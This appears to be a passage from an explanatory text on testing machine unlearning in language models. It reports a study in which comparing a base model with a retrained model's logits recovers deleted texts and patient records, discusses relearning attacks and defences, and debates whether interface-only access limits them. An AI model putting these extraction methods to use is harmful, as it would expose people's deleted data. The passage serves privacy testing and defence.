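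The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B on several datasets, then fine-tuned fresh copies with 10% of the data left out. For most datasets, the attacker knew the first half of each removed text and tried to recover the second half; on TOFU, the attacker knew the question and tried to recover the answer. The table shows the percentage of removed texts for which the attack's output contained all the missing words in the right order.

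| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new model alone reveals almost nothing, as it should. In another test, on invented patient records, an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth recovered 21% of the records using both models together, 14% using only the old one and none using only the new one.

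This leak is in the difference between the base model and the retrained model, which is largest on the removed text, so no test of the retrained model alone can find it. The retrained model is itself the reference, so its KL from the reference is zero by definition, and its extraction rate is the floor. Testers hope to see a high KL from the base model on forget text and a low KL on everything else, but an attacker can use that same pattern to find which predictions the deletion changed.

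Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the size of the forget set, lowered the recovery rate only slightly. Adding enough random noise to the training reduced the rate to about that of the old model alone, but the new model then remembered little more of the retained articles than a model never fine-tuned on them.

To check for this leak, a tester can compare what an attacker recovers using both models with what the attacker recovers using the old model alone. The result may overstate the risk in practice, because the attacker in the study has the weights or logits of both models and often half of each removed text. Using both models also helped less when the old model had memorised the data more thoroughly, since less was left to recover.

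The result is a reason for developers not to publish full logits, or to treat them as permanent once published. Anyone who saved the old model's logits before a deletion can compare them with the new model's, and developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testers may also find it convenient to store both models' logits on the forget set for computing KL and extraction scores, but these files need the same protection as the deleted text. Averages over many texts are much safer to publish than values for each token.

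### Models that users can reach only through an interface

A company that offers a model only as a chat service can argue that its users can't carry out most of these attacks. They can only send prompts and read answers, so they can't train a probe, quantize the weights or compare logits. They can get the content only if some prompt, asked often enough, produces it. An extraction test with varied prompts and many samples measures this directly, and information that stays in a middle layer harms nobody.

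Goel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a developer or regulator who needs proof of deletion must examine the model's internals, and that regulations such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require more than a change in behaviour. They compare testing a model's outputs to trying to break into a program from outside, and testing its internals to reading the source code.

The reply seems right for a copyright holder who objects that a chat service prints its articles. It is weaker when the interface gives customers more access. If they can fine-tune the model, they can run a relearning attack, and if the service returns log-probabilities, they can save them before a deletion. The reply also depends on the model staying behind the interface. A company may later release the weights, have them stolen, or train the next version from them, and knowledge that was harmless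 behind the interface could then return.

The reply doesn't apply to hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model. In that case, a relearning test that includes a control model never trained on the knowledge matters more than a low extraction rate. When a person has asked for her data to be deleted, whether the reply applies depends on whether the law requires that the model no longer reveal the data or no longer contain it, which is a legal question that no measurement can decide.
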